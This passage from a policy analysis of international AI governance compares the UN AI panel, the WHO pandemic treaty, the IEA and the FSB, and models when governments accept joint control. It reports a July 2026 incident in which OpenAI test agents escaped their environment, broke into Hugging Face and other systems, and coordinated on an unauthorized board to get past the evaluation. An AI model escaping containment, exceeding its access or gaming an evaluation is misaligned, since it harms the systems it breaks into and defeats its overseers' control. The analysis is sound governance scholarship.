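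The panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, followed on 21 September. It examined how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment that summer and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Drawing on both companies' disclosures, an outside investigation and wider research, the panel concluded that more capable systems with the wrong goals can get better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. It defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, but did not estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might happen.

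The panel's most useful finding for governance is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which supports the case for a shared incident hub. But the panel made no recommendations, and offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity only as options. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel raised the possibility that states will have to treat AI safety as part of their common security, not only as a question of how companies run themselves.

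The brief came out about two months after the break-in, much sooner than an IPCC schedule would allow. Publishing that quickly meant less checking. The panel released the brief as an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

### What governments did with the findings

Two days later, Bengio spoke at a Security Council meeting on AI chaired by France's foreign minister. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting system, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). He also called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc's *UN Security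 Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026)).

The panel may not prescribe policies such as licensing. Bengio is entitled to his own views, but listeners could easily mistake them for the panel's. A government that dislikes licensing would then have a reason to distrust the panel's science too, even though the panel has no power to license anyone.

Governments' responses mostly followed positions they already held. A Chinese-language account by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, summarizes the speeches. France wanted common rules within the UN and a global governance mechanism. Britain stressed company transparency and better protection against accidents, while China called for cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. The American delegate said rapid progress was no reason to pause, and the Russian delegate insisted that each state should decide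 its own controls. None of these positions involved giving the panel more power.

It is hard to find an action that the brief caused. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models appeared on the same day, so its drafters must have been reacting to the incident and to earlier warnings. Guterres has made the clearest use so far, telling the Security Council on 24 November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked them to use it to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks.

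### The dispute over tone and cause

At an event the day the brief came out, several panel members criticized apocalyptic language about AI. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" when asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said developers believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ressa complained that people treat AI risk either as the end of the world or as unimportant. Bengio warned against shouting and asked for a rational discussion that includes the uncertainty (New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026)).

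Their target was people in the industry, and the report does not describe an open split in the panel. But the experts' language varied a good deal that week. According to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), the panel said in its press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and Bengio told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent".

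A deeper disagreement concerns the cause of the incident. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents did what their designers had set them up to do, and that the panel presented a company's poor security and oversight as a mystery inside the model. They want legal liability for companies ahead of technical fixes. Dignum had served on the UN's earlier advisory body and knew the process well. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had similarly complained in July that the Preliminary Report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it.

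The charge is partly unfair. The panel said the immediate lesson was the neglect of basic cybersecurity, and it attributed the agents' behavior to deliberate corporate choices about training and deployment. It also discussed liability, though it noted that causation could be hard to prove and losses could be too large for one firm to pay. Still, the dispute matters for Haas's theory, in which specialists agree on the cause of a problem and on a preferred policy. AI experts do not yet agree on either, so a government that wants to do little can find a respected expert to support almost any reading of the same incident.

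### The likely path for the UN panel

The panel looks very unlikely to become a regulator. Its mandate rules out regulation, and General Assembly resolutions cannot give it power to bind states, so governments would need a treaty. The United States opposed appointing even an advisory panel. Governments would also have to replace the panel's 40 members, who serve as individuals, with a board of state representatives, which the halibut commission had from the start.

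A separate treaty that draws on the panel's findings is more plausible, since the environmental treaties mostly developed that way. AI shares one of the features that helped with ozone, in that a small number of companies make the products that matter most. But it has no agreed quantity for negotiators to limit, as they had with tons of CFCs. Training compute is only a rough measure of danger, and experts disagree about what else to use.

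An AI assessment panel could take a smaller step toward regulation, similar to the IPCC's role in setting methods for counting emissions. Governments could base a common reporting form on the panel's definition of an AI incident, or of loss of control, and later refer to that definition in a treaty. The panel would remain advisory, but its definition would gain legal force. Its members would first have to decide how to count an incident when they disagree about whether the model or the company failed.

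## What COVID-19 and the WHO Pandemic Agreement show about crises

Scientific findings alone have rarely persuaded governments to give an international body new powers, so hopes for an AI agency rest largely on a crisis. COVID-19 is the best recent test of whether a crisis can persuade them. It reached nearly every country within months and killed millions of people. The WHO already existed as a central health agency, and experts soon produced a detailed plan for strengthening it.

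Almost seven years later, the WHO has somewhat better rules but has lost its largest funder, and governments still haven't finished the treaty that was meant to be their main response.

### How governments acted in the first year

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, declared an international health emergency on 30 January 2020 and advised against restrictions on travel and trade. This advice was not binding, and most governments ignored it. By late April, the WTO had counted 80 countries and customs territories that had responded to the pandemic by banning or restricting exports, mostly of masks, medicines and medical equipment.

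Governments bought vaccines in a similar way. Anthony So and Joshua Woo reported in the medical journal *BMJ* that governments had reserved 7.48 billion doses from 13 manufacturers by 15 November 2020. Just over half of these were for high-income countries, which had 14% of the world's population.

The WHO and its partners set up COVAX, a joint scheme to buy vaccines for all countries. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022. Richer countries had their own contracts and were ahead of it in the queue. India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, also held back exports from the spring of 2021 to deal with its own outbreak.

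### From the first treaty call to an unfinished treaty

In May 2021, the Independent Panel, a group of experts who had reviewed the COVID-19 response at the request of WHO members, recommended adopting a framework convention on pandemics within six months. It also called for giving WHO investigators access to outbreak sites at short notice, creating a council of national leaders on health threats, and raising members' dues to cover two-thirds of the WHO's core budget. Governments took four years to adopt a treaty and never agreed to the site access or the council.

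| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January 2020 | Tedros declares an international emergency |
| March 2020 | Tedros describes COVID-19 as a pandemic |
| March 2021 | Leaders from every region call for a pandemic treaty |
| December 2021 | WHO members set up a body to negotiate it |
| 1 June 2024 | Members amend the International Health Regulations, having missed their first deadline for the treaty |
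| 20 May 2025 | Members adopt the Pandemic Agreement without its main annex |
| 19 September 2025 | The amended regulations take effect |
| 22 January 2026 | The United States leaves the WHO |
| 22 May 2026 | Members extend the talks on the annex by a year |
| 13 November 2026 | Members repeat their aim of finishing the annex by May 2027 |

The European Council led the call for a treaty in 2021, according to the Independent Panel's *IGWG 6 Statement* (2026). On 19 May 2025, a committee of the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO members, approved the text by 124 votes to none. Eleven countries abstained, including Russia, Italy, Poland, Iran and the Netherlands (IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*). The United States did not attend. The full Assembly adopted the Agreement by consensus the next day.

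Members reached that consensus partly by postponing the hardest subject. Under the missing annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, companies that use them would share some of the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests. The resolution that adopted the Agreement asked negotiators to finish the annex by May 2026 (WHO, 2025), but they missed that deadline too.

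The position in early December 2026 is therefore:

- **The annex:** Members have not agreed on it. Their target is the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).
- **Signature:** The Agreement is not open for signature, because that can happen only after the Assembly adopts the annex.
- **Ratification:** No state has ratified it, and none can yet. It needs 60 ratifications and takes effect 30 days after the sixtieth.

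Even if the Assembly adopts the annex on time, the Agreement will take effect more than seven years after the emergency declaration. The Chernobyl notification convention took effect six months after the accident.

### What the Agreement would centralize

The Agreement's most important central task is distributing medical products. Once the WHO's director-general declared a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they were produced. It would donate at least half of that share and offer the rest at affordable prices. The products would go where the health risk and need were greatest.

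These duties would come from contracts between the companies and the WHO. The WHO cannot give orders to governments, but it could still bind companies because it would help control access to pathogen samples and data the companies want. AI treaty drafters could copy this design, but no international AI body controls anything that developers need. Governments would have to supply the leverage, for instance through access to chips or markets.

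The Agreement's trigger is the kind some drafters of AI agreements favor. It relies on the power to declare emergencies, which the WHO's head already had under older health rules.

The Agreement centralizes coordination more than authority. The WHO would convene a supply network to estimate needs, help with purchasing and identify obstacles to delivery. Its staff would also serve the conference of member states that reviews the Agreement. A financial mechanism would identify gaps and help raise money, but the WHO would not control a large new fund.

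The text in WHO (2025) also gives the agency's staff and director-general no authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies, including by imposing travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns. According to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025), sovereignty came up several times in the negotiations, reflecting false online claims that the WHO was trying to take control from countries.

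The clauses on national behavior are mild. Countries "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted and temporary. They should avoid unnecessarily large stockpiles, and they must consider setting aside part of what they buy for countries in need. These clauses would not have prohibited the export restrictions of 2020 or the early vaccine contracts. The 20% share could still have made a large difference, because the WHO would have received doses from the beginning instead of waiting behind richer buyers.

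Enforcement is weaker still. Countries would report on themselves, and a committee would make non-binding recommendations in a "non-punitive" way. A dispute would go to arbitration only if both sides agreed. After two years as a party, a country could give notice and leave a year later.

### Why the annex is unfinished

Developing countries fear that they will hand over samples and then wait for vaccines again, while countries with large drug industries fear that heavy obligations will slow research. Both concerns are reasonable, and the Agreement requires access and benefits to be "on an equal footing".

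*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing models that negotiators had in July 2026. The Africa Group's model would keep samples and raw data in national or regional institutions, and users would accept binding terms before getting access. The EU's model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access. Both models include some legally binding contracts and a WHO-coordinated laboratory network.

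The two sides disagree about when a company's obligations should begin and how much of the contract the annex should specify. In December 2025, more than 80 states, many of them African, proposed complete standard contracts. The EU and other industrialized countries warned that strict terms from the earliest stage of research could burden small firms and encourage companies to bypass the system.

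Companies may find it easy to bypass the pathogen-sharing system, because they can sometimes work from a genetic sequence without a physical sample. In November, Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access (Cullinan (2026), *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Tedros urged negotiators to accept a workable system and improve it later, but in September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan (2026), *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

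Governments had a model for the Pandemic Agreement's annex and have still had a long dispute over it, which weakens the case for having a treaty ready before an AI crisis. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in protest at the price of the vaccines that companies made from them. In 2011, WHO members adopted a framework for pandemic influenza, under which vaccine makers sign contracts promising the WHO part of their production or other benefits. The dispute is over extending the same bargain to other diseases.

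The reason may be that governments bargain harder once they know who gains, a pattern Jupille and colleagues identified. By the time these talks began, every government knew where it had stood in the vaccine queue. An AI crisis might have the same effect by revealing which countries owned the important models and which depended on them.

### The amended health regulations

The less ambitious reform, a set of amendments to the International Health Regulations, got further. The Regulations require countries to report dangerous outbreaks and maintain basic defenses against them. Amendments bind every participating state that does not reject them by a deadline, so they can take effect without each state ratifying them. Members adopted the latest amendments on 1 June 2024, and these took effect less than sixteen months later.

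The process began in January 2022, when the Biden administration proposed a broad package. Other members then submitted more than 300 proposals, and a much smaller set survived. The amendments made four main changes:

- a new highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which the Pandemic Agreement would use as its trigger
- a national authority in each country to coordinate its work under the regulations
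- a role for the WHO in helping countries get access to medical products
- a committee of member states to discuss how well the regulations are working, and a mechanism to coordinate funding

Members rejected an earlier alert level for events that were not yet international emergencies. The United States and the European Union had wanted stronger compliance checks, but the new committee can only advise and help. In *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026), the Independent Panel called the improvements significant, especially for detecting threats and giving countries access to money and medical products. The Panel had campaigned for reform, but it had asked for much more, so its approval is some evidence that the improvements matter.

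Eleven of the 197 participating states rejected the amendments. Seven of them, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, said they first needed parliamentary approval. The United States, Argentina, Israel and Italy appear to have had political reasons.

The International Health Regulations define the WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice, and the amendments did not change that. Yet VOA's *US Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations*, an editorial from the American government's broadcaster, falsely claimed that the amendments would let the WHO order global lockdowns. The claim shows how easily a modest reform can become a dispute about sovereignty.

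Because the agency already existed, members could change binding rules through an opt-out procedure they had accepted decades earlier. This was a major advantage, and the AI summits and the Network have no similar procedure.

### The American withdrawal

President Trump first tried to leave the WHO in 2020, over its response to COVID-19. He began the process again on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The US health department's fact sheet, *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, gives the WHO's handling of the pandemic as a main reason, along with its failure to reform and lack of independence.

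The United States had recently been paying about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to the department's figures. Together these equal almost a third of the WHO's yearly core budget for 2026–27. The US government has also recalled its staff and contractors from WHO offices and stopped taking part in technical groups.

The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but the United States reserved a right to leave when it joined in 1948, provided it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed. In early 2026 it still owed around $260 million (Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May*). The Assembly responded in May by suspending American voting rights for its 2027 meeting. Argentina, which made no such reservation in 1948, has also announced that it is leaving, and Health Policy Watch's *WHO Assembly Declines Argentina's Withdrawal*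 reports that members left Argentina's status unresolved.

### The WHO before and after

| Property | Early 2020 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | A founding treaty and binding health regulations | The same, with stronger regulations; the Pandemic Agreement is not in force |
| Staff and budget | Core budget of about $3.8 billion for 2020–21; heavy reliance on voluntary gifts | Core budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27; large job cuts; higher dues |
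| Power to bind members | Binding duties to report and prepare; emergency advice only | A few more duties, many of them subject to national law and resources; emergency advice only |
| Power to inspect | Needs the host country's consent | No change |
| Breadth of membership | 194 states, including all the great powers | The United States has left; Argentina's status is unresolved |

The core budget has grown about 11% since 2020–21, less than inflation. Tedros had proposed $5.3 billion for 2026–27 but cut the proposal as money became scarce, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). According to Particle News' *WHO Board Weighs U.S. Withdrawal as Agency Seeks $1 Billion*, WHO laid off 1,241 staff and another 1,162 left.

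The increase in members' dues may matter more than the size of the WHO's total budget. Dues covered only 14% of the core budget in 2022, and donors often attach conditions to the rest. Members have agreed to raise that share to 50% in stages, and they approved a second increase of 20% in May 2025. If they keep paying, the WHO will have more control over how it spends its money, though its budget will be smaller.

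Inspection is the clearest missed opportunity. An international team studying the origin of the virus did not reach Wuhan, where doctors had found the first known cases, until January 2021, after long negotiations with China. The Independent Panel proposed short-notice access to address this problem, but neither the amended regulations nor the Pandemic Agreement includes it. Governments that did not agree to admit health inspectors after millions of deaths may be even less willing to admit AI inspectors to laboratories that hold commercial and military secrets.

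The pandemic did not bring the rest of global health under the WHO either. In 2022 governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to pay for preparedness. WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* attributes fragmentation and duplication in the field to the growing number of organizations. Members began a joint reform process in May 2026, but Health Policy Watch reports that the process will not recommend any specific mergers or changes to organizations' mandates. This supports the pessimists' view of lock-in, since governments ruled out recommending mergers even when money was short.

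### How much this says about AI

The record counts against the crisis view more than a lack of progress would. The pandemic produced some gains, mainly the amended regulations and higher dues, but it also gave the United States its main stated reason for leaving the WHO. A central agency is easy to blame when something goes wrong in its field, whether or not it could have prevented it.

The gains look better when compared with what governments originally wanted. The leaders who called for a treaty in 2021 asked for cooperation, and few proposed giving the WHO authority over national policy. The experts' more ambitious plan mostly failed, but governments had never adopted it. On this reading, the pandemic shows, much as Chernobyl did, that a shock can speed up reforms governments already find acceptable.

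A more serious objection is that COVID-19 is weak evidence about AI because the WHO already existed. Governments had less need to build something new, whereas they might feel that need strongly after a disaster in a field with no agency. But having an agency also made reform easier. Members already had a staff, a yearly assembly and a procedure for changing the rules, and they still gave the WHO little new authority. To create an AI agency, they would have to agree on all of those as well as on its authority.

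Two other differences could make agreement on AI easier. Pandemic measures closed schools and shops, which made many people resent international health rules, whereas limits on training frontier models would directly affect only a few companies. The pandemic also receded while governments were still negotiating, and they lost much of their urgency. Dangerous AI models would probably stay in use and keep improving, so public attention might last longer.

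The small number of frontier developers could help too, since fewer governments would have to agree. But vaccine production was also concentrated, which let the producers' home governments and the richest buyers secure supplies first. Governments with leading AI developers would have a similar advantage in a crisis and could use it to restrict exports and keep the best models for themselves.

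## Whether an AI catastrophe would lead to an agency or to national control

Supporters of the crisis view hope that a disaster would convince governments that none of them can stay safe alone, so they would put the most dangerous models under joint control. But a disaster could also make each government want tighter control of its own developers, through licensing, secrecy, export bans or public ownership, and less willing to share that control with foreigners. Both outcomes are plausible because a disaster can increase both the benefits and the drawbacks of joint control.

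### A rule for one government's choice

Suppose a government has to choose between joint control of frontier AI and controlling it alone. By a simple rule, it prefers joint control if

*A* > *L* + *C*

- *A* is the expected loss that joint control would avoid, beyond what the government could avoid by itself.
- *L* is the value of the lead over rivals that the government would give up.
- *C* is the expected cost of a rival's cheating, which is the chance of cheating multiplied by the damage it would do. A 20% chance of damage worth 10 counts as 2.

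The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Situation | Avoided loss (*A*) | Lead (*L*) | Cheating (*C*) | Total cost (*L* + *C*) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 | National control |
| After it, if the lead is worth the same | 10 | 5 | 2 | 7 | Joint control |
| After it, if the lead is worth more | 10 | 10 | 2 | 12 | National control |

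In the last row, joint control would avoid five times as much loss as it would have before the crisis, but the government still refuses it. The lead could well become more valuable, because a model that can shut down a power grid by accident could also be used to do so deliberately. A government that has just seen such an accident may want to own the best such model, or at least the best defense against it.

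Better inspection would lower *C*, but not by enough to favor joint control in the last row, where the benefit and the cost would both be 10 even with no risk of cheating. The leading state would also have to keep part of its lead or get something in return. The MIRI treaty draft offers something of this kind by giving the United States and China vetoes.

A government that trusts its own regulators has less reason to want an agency, however frightened it is. Suppose a government learns from a crisis that frontier AI threatens a loss of 10, and believes its own regulators could prevent 6 of it. Joint control could then prevent at most another 4, which is less than the 7 the government would give up by accepting it in the original example.

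Countries without frontier developers have almost no lead to lose. If *L* is 0 and *C* is 1, joint control is worthwhile for them even before the crisis, when *A* is only 2. This may partly explain why many middle powers signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models while the United States and China did not.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump said he had not wanted to do much with China on AI "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The two governments had announced their incident channel three days earlier, so he was willing to accept an arrangement that gave up almost none of that lead.

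The rule leaves out the influence of companies, voters and rival ministries on the decision, and no official can measure the quantities it uses. Joint control by two leading powers also requires both to prefer it. The rule is still useful for comparing crises, because it separates the fear a crisis causes from its effect on rivalry.

### The oil shock and the International Energy Agency

In October 1973, Arab oil producers began cutting supplies to countries that supported Israel, and prices rose to record levels. About 13 months later, industrial countries created the International Energy Agency (IEA) and gave it binding powers.

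They had been badly prepared. The IEA's official history, published in 1994, says that weak institutions made decisive action nearly impossible during the crisis, but that years of optimistic and passive oil policy were more to blame. It adds that specialists whose warnings had too little effect before the crisis had considerable influence after it.

Governments also had texts to build on. The OECD's *Decision of the Council Establishing an International Energy Agency* (1974) refers to a 1971 recommendation on stockpiling oil and a 1972 decision on sharing it among European members in an emergency. The later agreement was much stronger than those texts, but their existence supports the case for preparing drafts before a crisis.

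The decision of 15 November 1974 named 16 participating countries, including the United States, Japan, West Germany and Britain. Norway, which was becoming an oil exporter, took part under a special agreement, according to the European Commission's *International Energy Agency*. The usual count of founding members is therefore 17. The exporters behind the embargo were not invited, and only OECD countries could join.

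France had attended the Washington conference that February, where oil importers discussed a common response, but a note to *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (1975) records that it did not sign the agreement. It abstained in the OECD Council, along with Finland and Greece. Under OECD rules, an abstention does not block the other members, so they could create the agency inside the OECD without French approval. France joined in 1992, according to the IEA.

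The founders gave the agency unusual powers for an economic body. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, here in its 2022 version, requires each member to hold emergency reserves and have a plan ready for cutting oil use. It sets two main triggers:

| Fall in the group's oil supply, as a share of normal consumption | What each member must do |
|---|---|
| At least 7% | Cut consumption by 7% and share available oil |
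| At least 12% | Cut consumption by 10% and share available oil |

The agency's staff first find that supplies have fallen, or will fall, past a trigger. Government representatives then have up to eight days to review the finding. The members must carry out the measures within 15 days unless they vote to stop or change them. Stopping them takes a special majority, which under the present voting weights means at least 23 of the 30 countries listed. A few reluctant governments therefore cannot block action by refusing to agree, though they could in most international organizations.

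The United States has 45 of the 190 combined votes, far more than any other member, because votes are weighted partly by oil consumption. Obligations not already in the treaty still need unanimity.

Under the rule, the embargo raised the avoided loss without raising the value of any member's lead over the others. The members were mostly importers facing the same outside supplier, and the agreement required them to share oil, not to give up a technology that protected them from one another. Cheating was also easier to notice because oil stocks and shipments could be counted. Both conditions are harder to meet for frontier AI, because the leading powers are each other's main rivals and there is no agreed measure of a dangerous capability.

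The agency has been useful, but in emergencies governments have preferred to coordinate releases of oil rather than rely on the compulsory sharing they designed in 1974. Its first collective action came in January 1991, during the Gulf War, more than 16 years after its founding. Members had developed a looser system of coordinated measures in response to the oil disruption of 1979–81, and the official history describes the 1991 action as essentially of that type. The agency acted again in 2005 and 2011, and twice in 2022.

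### The financial crisis and the Financial Stability Board

G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) even faster. They announced it in London on 2 April 2009, less than seven months after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008.

They could move quickly because they enlarged an existing body. The G7 had created the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The new board took over the forum's work and its secretariat in Basel, hosted by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. The board also added the rest of the G20, including China, India, Brazil and Russia, whose cooperation mattered more than it had ten years earlier. Most smaller countries have no seat and take part through regional groups.

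The FSB coordinates regulators, identifies weak points in the financial system and reviews whether members have adopted agreed standards. Under its charter, membership creates no legal rights or obligations. It cannot inspect a bank or fine a government.

The Financial Stability Board can influence what national regulators do. Since 2011 it has published a list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy, and regulators require those banks to hold more capital. An AI body could similarly name the developers that need the closest scrutiny and leave governments to apply the rules.

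After the 2008 financial crisis, governments gave the new binding powers to national and regional authorities. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 gave American regulators new authority over large financial firms, and the European Union opened three supervisory authorities in January 2011. Governments therefore combined a weak international board to align their rules with much stronger national and regional regulators.

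| | International Energy Agency | Financial Stability Board |
|---|---|---|
| Time from shock to new body | About 13 months | Less than 7 months |
| Included | 16 OECD countries, and Norway by special agreement | All G20 members and several other financial centers |
| Left out | Oil exporters behind the embargo, most developing countries, and France until 1992 | Most smaller countries |
| Resulting power | Binding duties on reserves, oil use and sharing | Standards, reviews and recommendations |
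| Existing host | OECD | Bank for International Settlements |

Neither body combined strong powers with a membership that included the main rivals. The energy agency could bind its members because the adversary was not one of them, while the FSB could include both the United States and China because they could refuse nearly everything it asked of them. An AI agency able to restrain a race between those two countries would need strong powers and both countries as members. Both cases were chosen because a crisis quickly produced a body, so they don't show how often that happens.

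### The July 2026 incident

The best recent test case for AI is much smaller than an oil embargo or a banking collapse. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when they escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Around 1,200 exchanged messages and files on an unauthorized board, looking for a way to get past the evaluation.

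Other organizations were affected. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed break-ins to four accounts across four public services, and the technology company Modal Labs said an agent had entered its systems. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

The table lists nine prominent responses up to early December 2026, including broader measures that followed the alarm over the incident.

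| Date | Type | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | Company | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their findings | Information |
| 21 September | International | UN scientific panel's brief on agents | Advice |
| 21 September | International | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Request to explore an institution |
| 23 September | International | Security Council meeting | Discussion |
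| 26 September | Bilateral | US–China incident channel announced | Promise to exchange warnings |
| 29 September | Company pledge | White House accord | Promise of audits and internal controls |
| By 30 September | Litigation | Class action against OpenAI | A claim under existing law |
| 9 November | International | Paris Declaration | Promise of common testing methods |
| 23 November | International | Bridgetown summit in Barbados | Request for a common framework |

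None of the nine gave a public body new legal authority. Five produced information, advice, discussion or requests. Three promised practical arrangements that could become useful, and the lawsuit relied on a court's existing powers. Including other lawsuits and investigations under existing law would not change that result.

The international responses were the most numerous but required little. The U.S.-China channel could be valuable in an emergency, but by mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

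The White House accord is the clearest evidence about national control, because the United States has the most leading developers. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, hire independent auditors, and have a board committee at each company review the results.

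Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. House Speaker Mike Johnson described its commitments as voluntary, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort, and the accord's text says its steps might later become law. But that same day he promised that the government would not limit AI development. Congress was at an impasse over legislation, which Trump opposed.

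So the July incident led to neither an agency nor much new national control in the United States. The government relied mainly on the companies to police themselves. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they pledged. The accord could still matter if its audits become routine, because a later law or international agreement could then make them compulsory.

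Lawyers in the class action argue that the break-in violated a California computer-fraud law and that the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI, Duball reports. A large judgment could change companies' behavior faster than a treaty, but it would do so through national courts.

The desire for national control extends beyond the leading AI powers. At the Bridgetown summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley was asked whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off its access to a company's models in an emergency. She agreed and said it should be a condition of sale, allAfrica reported. A kill switch would protect a small country from some failures of the systems it uses, but not from an agent attacking from abroad.

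In a video message to the summit, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris text. The list published the day after the meeting had half as many governments. Macron also argued that companies should have to accept the text's principles to enter markets. Governments could impose this condition through their own laws. If enough large markets did so together, they would give the voluntary text real force without creating an agency.

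The incident was so mild that it is weak evidence of what would happen after a catastrophe. In the rule's terms, *A* probably rose only a little, while Trump's comments suggest that the United States still put a high value on *L*.

### How the kind of crisis matters

A larger disaster might not produce a better result, because the disaster's cause affects how much a lead is worth and how much rivals trust each other. The figures in this table are again invented, and apply to a government with leading AI developers.

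| Crisis | Avoided loss (*A*) | Lead (*L*) | Cheating (*C*) | Total cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 10 | 5 | 2 | 7 | Joint control |
| Misuse by a private group | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | Evenly balanced |
| Attack by a rival state | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 | National control |
| Even chance of accident or attack | 10 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 11 | National control |

A catastrophe is most likely to lead to an international agency if it is an accident that harms several countries, including the one whose company built the system. Such an accident would be hard to call an act of war. It may also make a national lead in AI less valuable, since a system that its owner cannot control is not very useful as a weapon.

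Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, said the July incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Joint standards make sense if governments come to see these as problems with frontier AI in general, but if they blame one careless company, they can regulate it at home. Duball also cites reporting that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the incident, which makes it easier to blame the company. Similar accidents at both American and Chinese companies would be harder to blame on one firm.

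Even after a serious accident, governments might centralize little more than the reporting of accidents, as they did after Chernobyl.

**Misuse.** If a terrorist group used AI to make a weapon, rival governments would have a common enemy, as oil importers did in 1973. They would have good reason to share warnings, protect model weights from theft and agree on which AI abilities companies should restrict. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Security Council in November that military uses of AI were within reach of non-state armed groups as well as states.

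But police, intelligence agencies and licensing offices would do most of this work, and they answer to national governments, so the invented figure for avoided loss is lower here. The likely international body would resemble the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and pressures countries that do not apply them. It would be more useful for keeping dangerous models from criminals than for restraining the governments and companies that own them.

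An AI attack by one great power on another would be the catastrophe least likely to lead to an international agency. The victim would want stronger models for defense and retaliation, and would have new evidence that its rival could not be trusted. It would probably bring its developers under closer government control and share information with allies.

Those allies might create an effective organization of their own. The energy agency is a precedent for binding cooperation among countries that face the same outside pressure. Fear of another attack could also eventually push the rivals toward arms control, but an agency created for that purpose would follow a period of intense national control.

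Suppose a hospital network fails across several countries after an AI agent enters its systems. One government says a rival sent the agent, while the rival blames an accident at a private company. If the first government thinks the two explanations are equally likely, its expected cost of joint control is 11, halfway between 7 and 15. It refuses joint control, although it would have accepted if it had been certain of an accident.

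On these figures, it would need to be at least 62.5% confident that the cause was an accident before joint control became worthwhile. A fast and credible investigation could therefore affect whether it accepts joint control, as well as establish what went wrong. The long wait for an international team to reach Wuhan shows how hard it is to arrange access once governments have begun to blame each other.

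In the July case, OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator, send two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to work at the company for a total of six days (METR, 2026). OpenAI could redact their report, but METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from the redactions it noted. A company can offer this kind of access to reassure the public, but a rival government would want to help choose the investigators and to agree on their right of entry before a crisis.

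Those investigators might find that the incident was an attack, which would make joint control less likely. But if it was an accident, early proof could keep both governments from treating it as a reason to race. A standing investigation team would also be much easier to create than an agency with power over training, because neither government would have to give up its lead to join.

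## Whether an agency needs the United States and China behind it

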